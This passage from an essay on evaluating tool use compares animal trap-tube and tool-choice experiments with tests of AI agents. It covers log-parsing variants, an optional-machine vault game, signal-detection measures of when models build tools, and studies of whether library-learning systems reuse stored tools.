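Chimpanzees did somewhat better. *Comprehension of cause-effect relations in a tool-using task by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* (Limongelli, Boysen and Visalberghi, 1995) reports that two of five chimpanzees learned to avoid the trap. With the trap off centre, one of the two made a single mistake, on its first attempt, and the other made three mistakes in 30 trials. The researchers concluded that the two probably understood how their action produced the result. But Martin-Ordas, Call and Colmenares (2008) point out in *Tubes, tables and traps* that a chimpanzee could also have succeeded with the rule "push the food away from the trap".

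Daniel Povinelli's group repeated the upside-down tube test. Only one of their chimpanzees, Megan, had learned to avoid the working trap. With the trap upside down, she pushed from the end farther from the food on 39 of 40 trials, and the group concluded she did not understand what the trap did.

### Why people also avoid a harmless trap

Taylor and Gray (2014), in *Is there a link between the crafting of tools and the evolution*, explain the reasoning behind this control. An animal that merely associates the trap with losing food should keep avoiding it after it has been turned over, while an animal that understands the trap should ignore it, because objects don't fall upwards. New Caledonian crows and woodpecker finches ignore the upside-down trap, but adult humans do not. Taken at face value, this result would mean that these birds understand the trap better than adult humans do.

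Francisco Silva and colleagues published the human results in 2005. They gave ten students a wooden rod and a set of tubes, each with a chocolate inside. The students avoided the working trap whenever possible. When the traps were upside down and the chocolate was nearer one end, they pushed from the far end on 36 of 40 trials. When the chocolate was in the middle, they chose each end equally often. They seem to have moved the chocolate the shortest distance, whether or not there was a trap.

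Silva and colleagues also showed 19 students drawings of a table with two rakes, each of which could pull in a reward. One side of the table had a hole, but it was outside the reward's path. Fifteen students chose the side without a hole in one drawing, and sixteen did in another. Most explained that this made losing the reward less likely, so it was their understanding of what holes do that led them to avoid a harmless one.

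These results remove most of the upside-down tube's value as a control. A subject following Rb's rule should push from the far end on nearly every trial, and people who understood the trap did so on 90% of trials. If a chimpanzee with the same understanding would behave as these people did, the likelihood ratio for understanding over the rule is about 0.9, so Megan's choices are very weak evidence against understanding.

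The behaviour of an animal that ignores the upside-down trap is also hard to interpret. Martin-Ordas and Call (2009), in *Assessing Generalization Within and Between Trap Tasks in the Great Apes*, note that turning the tube over changes its appearance as well as its function, so the animal may treat it as a new problem.

### Apes, rooks and crows

Mulcahy and Call (2006), in *How great apes perform on a modified trap-tube task*, changed the action the task required. They let ten apes either push the food away or rake it towards themselves, and nine preferred to rake. Two orangutans and a chimpanzee consistently avoided the trap when it worked and stopped avoiding it when it was upside down. All three then failed the original version, in which they had to push. Either pushing was hard enough to hide what they knew, or they had learned something about raking that did not extend to pushing.

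Seed, Tebbich, Emery and Clayton (2006), in *Investigating Physical Cognition in Rooks Corvus frugilegus*, avoided the problem with the upside-down tube by putting two traps in each tube, only one of which could hold the food. In one tube, the food slid across the harmless trap, and in the other it fell through and the bird could collect it from below. Unlike with the upside-down tube, a bird that moved the food the wrong way out of habit lost it.

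Seven of the eight rooks solved the first tube, and all seven still succeeded after its appearance was changed. The researchers then gave them two more tubes that had no visual feature in common that could guide a correct choice. Six of the seven rooks failed, which suggests that they had relied on what the earlier tubes looked like. The researchers thought the one that passed, a female, might have worked out an abstract rule without understanding the forces involved. Martin-Ordas and Call add that the last two tubes contained unfamiliar parts, which may itself have lowered the scores.

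In 2009 Alex Taylor and colleagues tested whether New Caledonian crows could transfer a solution to different apparatus. *Folk Physics for Crows?* (Taylor, 2020) reviews the results. Three of six crows learned to get food from a trap tube, and they still succeeded after the researchers removed irrelevant features, including the blue rim of the hole. The same three then solved a trap table, where a crow chooses between two pieces of food on a flat surface, one of them behind a hole. They succeeded from the first trial, although the table looked nothing like the tube.

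The crows might have solved the table without using anything they had learned from the tube. To check this, the researchers gave the table to eight other crows that had practised with sticks but had never seen a trap tube. None did better than chance in 20 trials. If half of all crows could solve the table without experience of the tube, as the first group's results might suggest, about four of these eight should have passed.

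The crows transferred what they had learned from a tube to a table, but they failed with a tube that had two holes, only one of which had a base that would catch the food. Avoiding "the hole" could not help them when there were two, and they did not switch to avoiding the base. Taylor concludes that the crows knew how food and holes relate but gave no sign of reasoning about gravity.

A later experiment found a similar limit. Researchers gave crows that had triggered a platform by pushing it with their beaks objects to drop on it. Objects of one colour were heavy enough to trigger it, and objects of another colour were too light. The crows showed no preference for the heavy ones, which suggests that they were trying to touch the platform and paid no attention to force.

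Testing one variant can also affect the next. Martin-Ordas and Call tested eight apes that had already solved a trap tube, and all eight chose correctly on their first trial with a working trap. The researchers then gave them a trap that looked identical but had no hole, and some of them a painted one as well. When the working trap returned, only three chose correctly on the first trial. Martin-Ordas and Call suspect that the apes had learned from the harmless versions that they no longer needed to avoid the trap. With a software agent, an evaluator can prevent this by starting the agent from the same saved state for each variant.

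In 2019, *Reasoning and Generalization in RL: A Tool Use Perspective* adapted the trap tube for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. Researchers in that field commonly measured generalisation with one set of unfamiliar tasks. The paper proposed several sets, each measuring one type of generalisation. A single average can hide that a program copes with new colours but fails when the apparatus works differently.

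### Choosing a substitute object

In the trap-tube experiments, the subject learns one solution and then faces a variant. With a language model, an evaluator can skip the first stage because the model has already learned which objects usually go together. The evaluator can offer one object associated with the usual tool and another that would work for the task.

In *Imitation versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) gave such a test to 42 children aged three to seven and 30 adults. One problem was to hold a hot cup of coffee without a cardboard sleeve. Participants could choose a coffee lid (which people associate with the sleeve), a plant pot (which would protect the hand) or a succulent (which was irrelevant). In a separate task, participants chose the object that went best with the usual tool.

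On the substitution task, children chose the object that would work 85.2% of the time and adults 95.7%. GPT-4 scored 75.9% and GPT-3.5-turbo 58.9%, according to *Reasoning about Affordances* (Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado, 2025). GPT-4 was about as good as adults at choosing the associated object (83.3% against 84.9%). It could therefore interpret the questions and identify the objects, so misreading the questions is unlikely to explain its lower score on the substitution task. Yiu and colleagues concluded that learning from large amounts of text may not be enough for inventing uses for tools.

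Gjerde and colleagues object that GPT-4 scored 9.3 points below the children, while the children scored 10.5 points below the adults, and nobody concluded that children cannot innovate. The objection is reasonable, because a score between chance and the adult level doesn't show how a child or a model chose.

A subject could also choose correctly half the time by simply rejecting the associated object and picking at random between the other two. GPT-4's score is well above that, but GPT-3.5-turbo's is not far from it.

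Gjerde and colleagues wrote 20 new problems so that they were less likely to be in the models' training data. Each problem came with four objects, two of them associated with the usual tool. For example, the objects for carrying water without a glass included a plate, a fork and a swimming cap. In a second experiment with 296 people, some participants chose from nine objects, and others saw the original four as pictures. The researchers also told some models to assess each object separately before choosing.

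| | Four objects, in words | Nine objects, in words | Four objects, in pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88.2% | 79.1% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 71.0% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4o, assessing each object | 86.0% | not tested | 83.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.3% | 65.3% | 47.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assessing each object | 81.0% | not tested | 59.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.7% | 35.3% | not tested |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51.0% | 32.3% | not tested |

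The nine-object version is the best test of whether a subject is using the simple rule. It had four associated objects, four irrelevant ones and one that would work, so a subject that rejected the associated objects and guessed among the rest would score 20%. GPT-4o scored 71%, eight points below people.

The pictures changed how the problem looked but kept the principle. GPT-4o did about as well with pictures as with words, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell by 28 points. Claude may have reasoned less well from pictures, or it may have failed to recognise some objects. An evaluator could distinguish between these explanations by first asking the model to name every object.

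The models' written answers help to explain the scores. GPT-3.5's answers included the fact that a swimming cap keeps water out, but not the inference that an upturned one would keep water in, and it chose the cap only 10% of the time. GPT-4o chose it every time. Both models did very badly on another problem, which was to cut a cucumber into cubes without a knife. The best object available was a ruler, which 80% of people chose. The models tended to choose a vegetable peeler, and their answers described the ruler as not sharp enough.

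All these models are from 2024 or earlier, so current models may score very differently. The test also has limits that apply to any model. Gjerde and colleagues accept that the models had probably read about people using familiar objects in unusual ways, even if they had not seen these particular problems. And a subject choosing from a list knows that one of the objects should work, whereas making a tool also requires working out what the tool should be.

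### A worked example: the longest wait in a server log

Code tasks can use the same logic. Suppose an online shop's server logs one line when it starts handling a customer's request and another when it finishes. Each line has the time, the word START or END, and the request number. The owner asks an agent for the longest time any customer waited.

In the first log, the server handles one request at a time. The agent writes a short tool that stores the time at each START, subtracts it from the time at the next END, and clears the stored time. The tool reports the largest difference. The evaluator then gives the agent three more logs and asks for the longest wait in each. The agent may run its old tool, edit it, or write a new one.

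| Version | Log | Longest wait | Result from the old tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10:00:01 START 17<br>10:00:03 END 17<br>10:00:05 START 18<br>10:00:09 END 18 | 4 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Surface variant | 17; open; 10h00m01<br>17; closed; 10h00m03<br>18; open; 10h00m05<br>18; closed; 10h00m09 | 4 seconds | Error |
| Principle variant | 10:00:01 START 17<br>10:00:02 START 18<br>10:00:06 END 18<br>10:00:09 END 17 | 8 seconds | Error |
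| Silent failure | 23:59:50 START 17<br>23:59:54 END 17<br>23:59:58 START 18<br>00:00:07 END 18 | 9 seconds | 4 seconds |

In the surface variant, the old tool finds no START lines and stops. The method still works once the agent changes how the tool reads a line. As with relabelling, success is evidence against recitation but not against using a template.

The principle variant looks like the original, but two requests overlap. The tool replaces the first start time with the second, clears it when request 18 ends, and then fails when request 17 ends because it has no start time to subtract. To get the right answer, the agent has to match lines by request number, which it could ignore in the original. If it only fixes the error, such as by skipping any END without a stored time, the tool will run but incorrectly report four seconds.

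An agent that makes the right change has adjusted its tool to a new requirement, but it may have done so by replacing one familiar template with another, because matching log lines by number is common in public code. The evaluator can make this less likely by adding an unusual convention. For example, the server might give a request a new number partway through and record the change in the log, so that the tool has to follow each request from one number to the next.

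In the last log, the second request runs past midnight. The lines contain no dates, so the tool calculates that this customer waited minus 86,391 seconds. It then reports its largest number, four, without any warning. The answer is plausible and happens to match the original one.

The silent case is the hardest of the three for an agent that reuses its tool without looking at the new log. In the other two, the agent gets an error message that shows roughly where the problem is. In the silent case, it has to notice that the clock has gone back to zero or check its result against the log. Evaluators should report this case separately, because averaging it with the others would hide whether the agent can detect a problem without an error message. They should also give it to human programmers, because they might miss the problem too.

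The evaluator needs to run the agent's original tool on every variant before drawing conclusions. A slightly different tool might not clear the stored time after each END. On the overlapping log, it would incorrectly report seven seconds without raising an error. A third agent might have matched requests by number from the beginning. Its tool would handle the overlap unchanged, which would be evidence that its original tool was general but wouldn't test whether the agent can adapt a tool.

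Like the students who avoided harmless holes, an agent may take an unnecessary precaution, such as including a check for midnight in a tool for a log that covers one afternoon. An evaluator should not treat this as a sign that the agent is following a template blindly, because the check does almost no harm and may reflect a good understanding of what can go wrong.

### How far a variant should lie from the original

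Povinelli and Henley object that nobody knows how much a new version should differ from past experience. This objection is easier to answer for an agent's tool than for an abstract concept, because the evaluator can choose the difference to suit the rival explanation being tested. The new version should differ enough that the rival explanation predicts a different result, but otherwise as little as possible, so that a capable agent doesn't fail for unrelated reasons.

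The evaluator can check some of this by running programs. If the rival explanation is that the agent reuses its tool unchanged, the evaluator can run the old tool on the variant to confirm that it gives a wrong answer. If the rival explanation is that the agent only renames things, the evaluator can write a program that replaces the old words and time format with the new ones. In the log example, this program would solve the surface variant but fail on the overlapping requests and on midnight, so success on either of those would require more than renaming.

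The number of changed lines is a poor measure of how far a variant is from the original task. Every line is different in the surface variant, yet the method is the same. The midnight log has the original format and order of events, with only the times changed, but the old method no longer works.

When two tasks differ in many ways at once, a lack of evidence for transfer is hard to interpret. Martin-Ordas and colleagues gave 20 apes a trap tube and a trap platform, a flat surface on which the ape had to move food away from a hole. The researchers considered the two tasks equivalent. Twelve apes solved the platform and eight solved the tube. Five solved both, about the number expected if success on one task were unrelated to success on the other. The apes may have learned nothing that applied to both tasks, or they may have understood each trap without noticing the similarity. The tasks also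 required different movements, which could have hidden a connection.

Martin-Ordas and Call later compared scores on four trap tasks and found a significant correlation in only two of the six possible pairs. Success on one task therefore may not predict success on another, even when an experimenter judges that the tasks share a principle and subjects do well on both.

Changing the original task in steps is safer. For the log, the evaluator could first change the words, then the order of the items on each line, then the way requests overlap. A final version could use the same principle in another setting, such as finding the longest hospital stay from records of admissions and discharges. If the agent fails only at the last step, the evaluator knows that the agent can adapt the tool within server logs and can look for what made the hospital records harder.

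The evaluator also needs a comparison group to support any claim that the first task helped. The crow researchers had eight birds that had never seen a trap tube. For an agent, the comparison group is a set of runs that start on the variant without an earlier log or stored tool. If these runs succeed as often as the others, the agent can solve the variant, which counts in favour of its ability to design a tool, but there is no sign that it transferred anything. If the runs that began with the original log do worse, the agent may be relying on its old tool after it stops being suitable, much as the apes did after their trials with harmless traps.

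## Separating finding the parts, deciding to build and using the tool

In the server-log example, we assumed that the agent would write a tool. With only four lines to read, an agent could also do the subtraction itself and give the right answer, so a success rate would not distinguish it from an agent that built a tool. Failures are just as hard to interpret, because the agent may not have found what it needed to make a tool, may have had everything and not made one, or may have made a good tool and used it badly.

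Tests that tell the agent to build a tool, such as *Tool-Genesis*, can measure ability but not inclination, meaning how often an agent builds a tool without being asked. Users usually ask for a result and leave the method to the agent. An agent that writes excellent scripts on request may still copy figures one by one when it chooses the method.

### A vault with an optional machine

Roshan Klein-Seetharaman, Daniel Wang and Andrew Xu designed a game in which building is optional. They named both the game and their study *Lomekwi*, after the site of the earliest known stone tools. The agent has to open *n* locked doors before it runs out of actions. It can examine an object, combine two objects it holds, or use an object on a door, and each of these counts as one action. Picking up an object doesn't count.

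When the agent examines a door, a key and a shard fall out. The key fits a random door, possibly one whose key the agent already has. The shard is one of two, three or four types, depending on the version of the game. One pair of types combines into a machine, and using the machine on a door produces that door's key. The instructions list "combine" among the possible actions but don't mention the machine. The agent can win by grinding (examining doors until it has every key) or by building the machine.

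The researchers relabelled the doors, keys, shards and machine in every episode, or round of the game. They tested three types of label on Claude Opus, with 40 episodes each, and the type affected how often it won. The model won 24 episodes with pronounceable nonsense words such as "skond", but it also imagined a fantasy game around them, with a "rune-sphere" and a hint that had never appeared. It lost track of its objects and won no episodes with random strings such as "5GOSZE6r". It won 26 with single letters, which the researchers then used throughout. An evaluator who tried only random strings might have concluded that the model could not play the game.

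The researchers wanted grinding to be possible but risky, so they based the action budget on how long it takes. An agent that already has *k* of the *n* keys finds a new one with probability (*n* − *k*)/*n*, so the next new key takes *n*/(*n* − *k*) examinations on average. Adding these up from the first key to the last gives *nH*ₙ, where *H*ₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*. Opening the doors takes another *n* actions. The budget is 20% more than this total, rounded down:

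*B* = ⌊1.2(*nH*ₙ + *n*)⌋

For ten doors, *H*₁₀ is about 2.93, so grinding takes 29.3 + 10 = 39.3 actions on average. The budget is 47. If the agent reserves ten actions for opening doors, it has 37 left for examinations and will find all ten keys 80.9% of the time.

Building is safer. Four shard types make six possible pairs. An agent that tries all six and then spends two actions on every door, one to get the key and one to use it, still has 21 actions for finding shards. That is enough to find all four types 99.1% of the time.

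These odds favour building only for an agent that knows about the machine. An agent that doesn't know about it has to spend actions trying combinations that may do nothing. By the same calculation, one failed combination would lower the chance of winning by grinding from 81% to 79%, and six would lower it to 66%.

### Splitting the success rate

The researchers measure four quantities:

- *C*, or "curiosity", is the share of episodes in which the agent at some point holds both of the right shards.
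- *R*, or "recognition", is the share of those episodes in which it builds the machine.
- *E*, or "efficiency", is the share of episodes with a machine that it wins.
- *S* is the share of all episodes that it wins.

Every win happens either with the machine or without it, so

*S* = P(win and build) + P(win without building)

The agent can't build the machine without first holding the parts. The first term is therefore P(hold) × P(build, given hold) × P(win, given build), which is *C* × *R* × *E*. If *G* stands for the second term, the result is

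*S* = *CRE* + *G*

This equation follows from the definitions, so it holds however the agent thinks. The table applies it to two imaginary agents that play 100 episodes each.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Holds the right shards | 80 of 100 (*C* = 0.80) | 90 of 100 (*C* = 0.90) |
| Builds the machine | 40 of 80 (*R* = 0.50) | 18 of 90 (*R* = 0.20) |
| Wins with the machine | 36 of 40 (*E* = 0.90) | 18 of 18 (*E* = 1.00) |
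| Wins without it | 42 of 100 (*G* = 0.42) | 60 of 100 (*G* = 0.60) |
| All wins | 78 of 100 (*S* = 0.78) | 78 of 100 (*S* = 0.78) |

Both agents win 78% of the time. Agent B is better than Agent A at finding the parts and using the machine, but builds it less than half as often.

The equation doesn't show how much an agent would gain by building more, because *G* shrinks as it does so. Agent A wins 42 of the 60 episodes in which it doesn't build, or 70%. If it built the machine whenever it held the parts, *R* would double. With its other rates unchanged, it would win 72 of 80 episodes with the machine and 14 of the other 20 without it. Its success would rise from 78% to 86%, although *CRE* alone would rise by 36 points.

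The names of the terms also suggest more than the researchers measured. An agent may hold the right shards because it picks up everything, which carries no penalty. It may build the machine by trying pairs at random, and with two shard types there is only one pair to try. Prior knowledge can also produce a high *R*. The researchers give the example of Voyager, the Minecraft agent, obtaining rotten flesh. Its language model had already learned in training that zombies drop it, so the agent had nothing to discover once it saw a zombie.

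### What the models did in the vault

Ten models each played 180 episodes, 20 for each combination of door count (nine, ten or eleven) and number of shard types (two, three or four). Three were Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, from smallest to largest), and seven were open models from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 families.

Larger models generally won more often, but they didn't always build more. Opus built the machine less often than Haiku, and the Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion parameters (27B) built it less often than the one with 4 billion. Curiosity and efficiency mostly rose with size, although efficiency dipped in the middle-sized Qwen3.5 model. The difference in building therefore came from *R*, as the larger models more often held the right shards without combining them.

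In a harder version of the game, the agent had to combine shards into larger pieces and then combine two of those into the machine. Sonnet and Opus took the first step far less often than Haiku, but when they did, they were about as likely as Haiku to take the second. The researchers suspect a selection effect, since a model reaches the second step only in episodes where it was already inclined to combine things.

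The evidence for a trend with model size is thin. The researchers left four of the ten models out of their size comparison because these models built so rarely that their efficiency was hard to estimate. That is a good reason to omit their efficiency, but their low building rates are still informative. One of the four was the smallest Qwen3.5 model, and including it would probably make building in that family rise with size before it falls. The other three were all the Qwen2.5 models in the study, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, and their low building rates suggest that model family matters as well as size.

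### Long division with identical tools

In the second environment, the researchers gave Qwen models long-division problems with dividends of 8 to 16 digits, and between 4 and 20 tools. Each tool had a single-letter name and the same description, which said that calling it might or might not help. In principle, one tool returned the answer and the rest returned "no result". The model could call tools one at a time or do the division itself. The researchers instructed it to act efficiently under a strict limit on text.

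In the actual runs, no tool worked. The researchers scored each run several times, each time supposing that a different tool was the useful one and checking whether the model had called it. The method is sound, because a model would see the same "no result" messages until it reached the useful tool. It also means that "recognition" in this environment is the share of the tools that the model tries, so a model that tries 5 of 20 scores 0.25.

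The table gives the results for the Qwen3.5 family. In the last row, the models were also told that exactly one tool could solve the problem, but not which one.

| | 2B | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of calling the useful tool | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Average number of tool calls | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Rate of calling the useful tool when told that one works | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.60 |

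Without the added information, overall success rose from 0.46 for the smallest model to 0.88 for the largest. The smallest solved 35 of its 180 problems by hand, and the largest solved 157.

In the older families, the rate rose with model size and then fell. Qwen2.5 peaked at 0.72 with the 3B model and dropped to about 0.15 at 14B and 32B. Qwen3 peaked at 0.93 with the 8B model and dropped to 0.06 at 32B.

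The researchers conclude that small models try the tools because they can't do the arithmetic, while larger ones commit to working without tools and stop exploring. They attribute the dip among middle-sized models to overconfidence. When told that a tool works, the largest models call tools as a backup while still solving many problems themselves. The researchers see a mismatch between what models can do and when they use tools.

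### Whether the larger models made a mistake

The second environment can't confirm that larger models overlook chances to build. Its tools already exist and look identical, so the model has nothing to make or recognise. The falling rates show that larger Qwen3.5 models try fewer unknown tools.

For the 27B model, that was a reasonable choice. It solved 87% of the problems by hand, had no reason to think any tool worked, and had been instructed to be efficient. Animals can also be right to leave a tool alone. In *Flexible decision-making relative to reward quality and tool functionality in Goffin cockatoos* (Laumer, Bugnyar and Auersperg, 2016), birds chose between food they could eat at once and a tool that might get them other food. As a group, they considered both the quality of the food and whether the tool would work. A bird that ate the food because the tool was useless had not failed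 to recognise a tool.

This defence doesn't cover every model. Qwen3 32B solved none of its 180 problems by hand and still called only 6% of the tools. When told that one of them worked, it found the useful tool 85% of the time. This is the study's best evidence that a model can be able to use a tool it needs and still seldom try. But the researchers had switched off the reasoning mode of the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, in which a model works through a problem before acting. With it on, Qwen3 32B might have noticed that it couldn't do the division, or might have done it correctly.

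The jump from 0.02 to 0.60 in the largest Qwen3.5 model shows that it was able to call the tools even when its rate was low. The jump doesn't show that the low rate was an error, because the extra sentence gave the model a good reason to try the tools. The researchers suggest asking models to estimate their chance of solving a problem by hand before they choose. A model that estimated a 90% chance but succeeded 10% of the time would be overconfident. If its estimate were accurate, it might be right to ignore the tools.

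The samples are also small. Each model has 180 runs per environment, but *R* and *E* in the vault count only the episodes that reached the relevant stage. None of the models is among the strongest current ones, and newer agents often build tools without being directly told to. In *CUAWright*, Lu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol 105 desktop tasks, and it saved at least one script or other program in 89 of them (84.8%). In one task, it had to file a travel claim using receipts in an email account and charges in a bank account. It wrote one short script to open emails and another to search the bank's records.

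This agent did all its work through terminal commands, so saving a script took little extra work. The paper prints the instructions for a version with restricted file access but not for the main version, whose instructions may have encouraged it to write scripts. More importantly, Lu and colleagues did not include a matching set of tasks in which a script would be pointless, so the 84.8% could reflect either good judgement about when a script helps or a habit of writing one for every task.

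### A condition in which no tool is needed

The same doubt applies to Betty's wire hooks. Rutz and colleagues wanted a control task in which unbent wire already works, because a bird that bends wire out of habit would bend it anyway. The nearest evidence comes from other experiments in which Betty used sticks, bamboo skewers and thin dowels, and nobody reported any bending. But those materials hardly bend, so they are a poor substitute for wire.

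Other crows have done well in a test of this kind. Auersperg and colleagues describe an experiment in which crows had one loose stick and two more tied in a bundle. The crows undid the bundle only when it contained the stick they needed.

An evaluator can give an agent pairs of tasks that look similar but differ in whether a tool would help. For example, both versions of the travel claim could have thirty receipts, with a finished, correct list of the charges added to one of them. This is better than comparing thirty receipts with a single receipt, because an agent that writes a script whenever it sees many files would then seem to be judging whether it needs a script.

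In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) use a similar design for questions about physical tools. They ask models whether it is wise to use a humidifier in a very dry room and in a dangerously wet one, then ask the same about a dehumidifier. A model that answers yes to a humidifier in every room gets half the humidifier questions wrong, even if it can describe exactly what the machine does.

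The only change the vault game would need is fewer doors. With three doors, grinding takes 8.5 actions on average, and finding all four shard types would take 8.3 before the agent had combined anything, so the machine would usually come too late to help. The evaluator could let an agent discover the machine in a practice game and then test it with three doors and with ten. An agent that judges whether it needs the machine should build it much more often with ten doors.

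Whether a task needs a tool also depends on the agent. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, gave models tasks at three levels of difficulty, with suitable tools available. The small model Qwen3-1.7B made 864 tool calls on 750 easy tasks, but it may have needed many of them, because without tools it solved only 37% of the easy tasks, while Qwen3-32B solved 83%. An evaluator should therefore run each agent with tool-making switched off and classify a tool as unneeded only if that agent still succeeds reliably using similar resources.

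Models also use tools when they have little need for them. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports an average of 0.93 tool calls on simple school mathematics problems.

An agent can leave an unneeded tool alone without having judged the situation well. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models questions that they could answer from memory. Adding a tool that covered the same subject but could not answer the question reduced correct answers from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. It could identify an anemometer when it had no tools, but when given a weather tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information. A test that counted only tool calls would have scored this model highly for restraint, so the evaluator also has to check that the agent completes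 the tasks that need no tool.

### Telling judgement from habit

With both kinds of task, an evaluator can use signal-detection theory, which separates how well a subject tells two situations apart from how ready it is to respond in either. A hit is building a tool when the task needs one, and a false alarm is building one when it doesn't. If *H* and *F* are the rates of hits and false alarms, then

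*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity, *d′*, is 0 for an agent that builds equally often in both conditions and grows as the agent tells them apart better. The criterion, *c*, is positive for an agent reluctant to build and negative for one eager to build. The formulas assume that the agent's evidence of need follows a bell curve of the same width in both conditions. The rates in this table are illustrative.

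| | Builds when a tool is needed | Builds when no tool is needed | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual builder | 70% | 65% | 0.14 | −0.45 |
| Selective builder | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| Reluctant builder | 30% | 1% | 1.80 | 1.43 |

A test with only the first condition would give the habitual and selective builders the same score. But the habitual builder makes tools almost as often when they are useless, so its 70% is very weak evidence that it recognises a need. Each tool it builds multiplies the odds that the task needed one by a likelihood ratio of only 0.70/0.65, or 1.08, compared with 7 for the selective builder.

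The reluctant builder would rank last by building rate, even though it distinguishes the two kinds of task as well as the selective one does. The larger models in the vault may resemble it. The researchers used only versions of the game in which building was the better strategy, so we can't tell from their results whether those models were worse at judging when to build or needed a stronger reason to build.

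Real models with similar scores can differ in this way. Dong and colleagues compared two small models on a test in which some requests needed a tool and others did not. Averaged over the two kinds of request, the models' accuracies were 65% and 64%. One model seldom called the tool, even when it should have, and the other called it for most requests, including many that did not need it. The first should call tools more often and the second less often, which cannot be determined from their average accuracies.

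Instructions can change a model's criterion for using tools without improving its judgement of when it needs them. When Sun and colleagues told six models to use tools sparingly, the models made fewer calls on both hard and easy tasks. Accuracy fell by 11.1 points on the hard tasks, where the models needed the tools most, and by 6.3 on the easy ones. Telling a model that a particular tool works may have the opposite effect and increase its calls on all tasks. The division study can't rule this out, because it gave models this information only in conditions where they needed a tool.

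A model may also have information about whether it needs a tool without acting on it. Sun and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity, recorded before the models answered. Given one task that a model could solve without tools and one that it couldn't, the classifier identified the one it couldn't solve 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. As with the lever in Salay's machine, this shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it.

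Estimates of *d′* need a fair number of runs. With 100 independent runs in each condition, the 95% interval would be about −0.2 to 0.5 for the habitual builder and about 1.4 to 2.2 for the selective builder. If an agent builds in every run or in none, *z* is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which uses *d′* to measure how well people identify AI teammates, handles this by adding 0.5 to the count and 1 to the number of trials. With this correction, an agent that never builds in 20 runs where the tool isn't needed would have a false-alarm rate of 0.5/21, or about 2.4%.

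## Whether stored tools are reused and whether reuse explains the gains

New Caledonian crows often keep a stick after using it. After pulling a grub from a log, a crow may hold the stick under one foot or push it into a hole while it eats, then pick it up again. An observer who counted only the grubs could not tell whether the crow had reused one stick or made a new one for each grub.

The same difference doesn't show up in AI agents' success rates. An agent may build a tool at the right moment, save it in its skill library and never use it again. If its scores still rise, the improvement may come from extra attempts, extra computing or luck, even though the library seems to be working.

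### Use, direct reuse and soft reuse

An agent uses a stored tool when the tool appears in one of its solutions, and reuses it when the tool also appears in the solution to another task. A tool that appears in *n* + 1 solutions has therefore been reused *n* times. Direct reuse means calling or copying the tool unchanged, and soft reuse means adapting fragments of it. For example, the bookkeeper's agent directly reuses its invoice script if it runs the saved file to group the totals by supplier. Copying a few lines that handle decimal commas into a new script for scanned receipts is soft reuse.

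A tool used for only one task can still help with that task, because writing it may break a hard problem into easier parts. But the agent would have gained just as much if it had deleted the tool afterwards, so such a gain is not evidence that keeping a library helps.

### Two libraries that went almost unused

LEGO-Prover turns proofs written in ordinary mathematical English into formal proofs that the program Isabelle can check. Its prover writes the proofs while its evolver fills a shared library with lemmas, small proved statements that larger proofs can build on. The developers reported better results than earlier systems and credited the growing library.

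Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, searched the logs published by LEGO-Prover's developers. LEGO-Prover had learned more than 20,000 lemmas, but only 1,233 of them (about 6%) were given to the prover on an attempt that solved a problem. Only one lemma appeared word for word in two solutions, and none appeared in three. The researchers also searched for the lemmas' names to catch copies with small changes, and found six names that appeared in two solutions.

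They then ran TroVE, which writes Python functions to answer questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems. For each question, TroVE generates 15 programs and takes the most common answer. It writes five of the programs without using its function library, five that add a function to the library, and five that use a function already in it. After 3,201 test questions, the library held 15 functions. TroVE had reused two of them in correct solutions, both easy for most programmers to write: a test for perfect squares, reused once, and a test for prime numbers, reused twice.

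An ablation removes one component of a system to see whether performance depends on it. In TroVE, the researchers replaced the five library-using programs with programs of the other two kinds. Accuracy rose in three of the four subjects tested, and the rise was statistically significant in two. In number theory, for example, accuracy rose from 25.8% to 29.0%. The full system did slightly better in geometry, where its library held only lines that load standard Python packages.

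This ablation kept the total at 15 programs. If the researchers had deleted the five library-using programs without replacing them, the reduced system would have had only ten attempts at each question. It might then have scored lower just because it had fewer attempts, and the library would have seemed useful even if it was not.

For LEGO-Prover, the researchers gave each problem its own library so that nothing could carry over from one problem to another. This version solved only one problem fewer than the original, but they could afford to test just 12 problems. They suspect that LEGO-Prover gained from retrying failed lemmas and TroVE from taking a majority vote.

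The tasks may have offered little to reuse. After looking through MATH, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues tentatively concluded that its questions are too varied, and that Python's standard packages already cover most of what they have in common. The models were also weak by current standards, and TroVE, for example, ran on a version of CodeLlama with 7 billion parameters. The results show that reuse did not explain these two systems' scores, but not whether a better model would benefit from reuse on more repetitive tasks.

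### Detecting adapted copies

A search for exact text misses soft reuse, and LEGO-Prover's developers had argued that many lemmas helped mainly as examples to adapt. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, tested this with a form of edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into another. They counted the words that someone would have to delete or replace for the lemma to appear, in order, within the solution. Adding words costs nothing, because a lemma normally makes up only part of a longer proof. For a lemma of *N* words, this gives

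similarity = 1 − (deletions + replacements) / *N*
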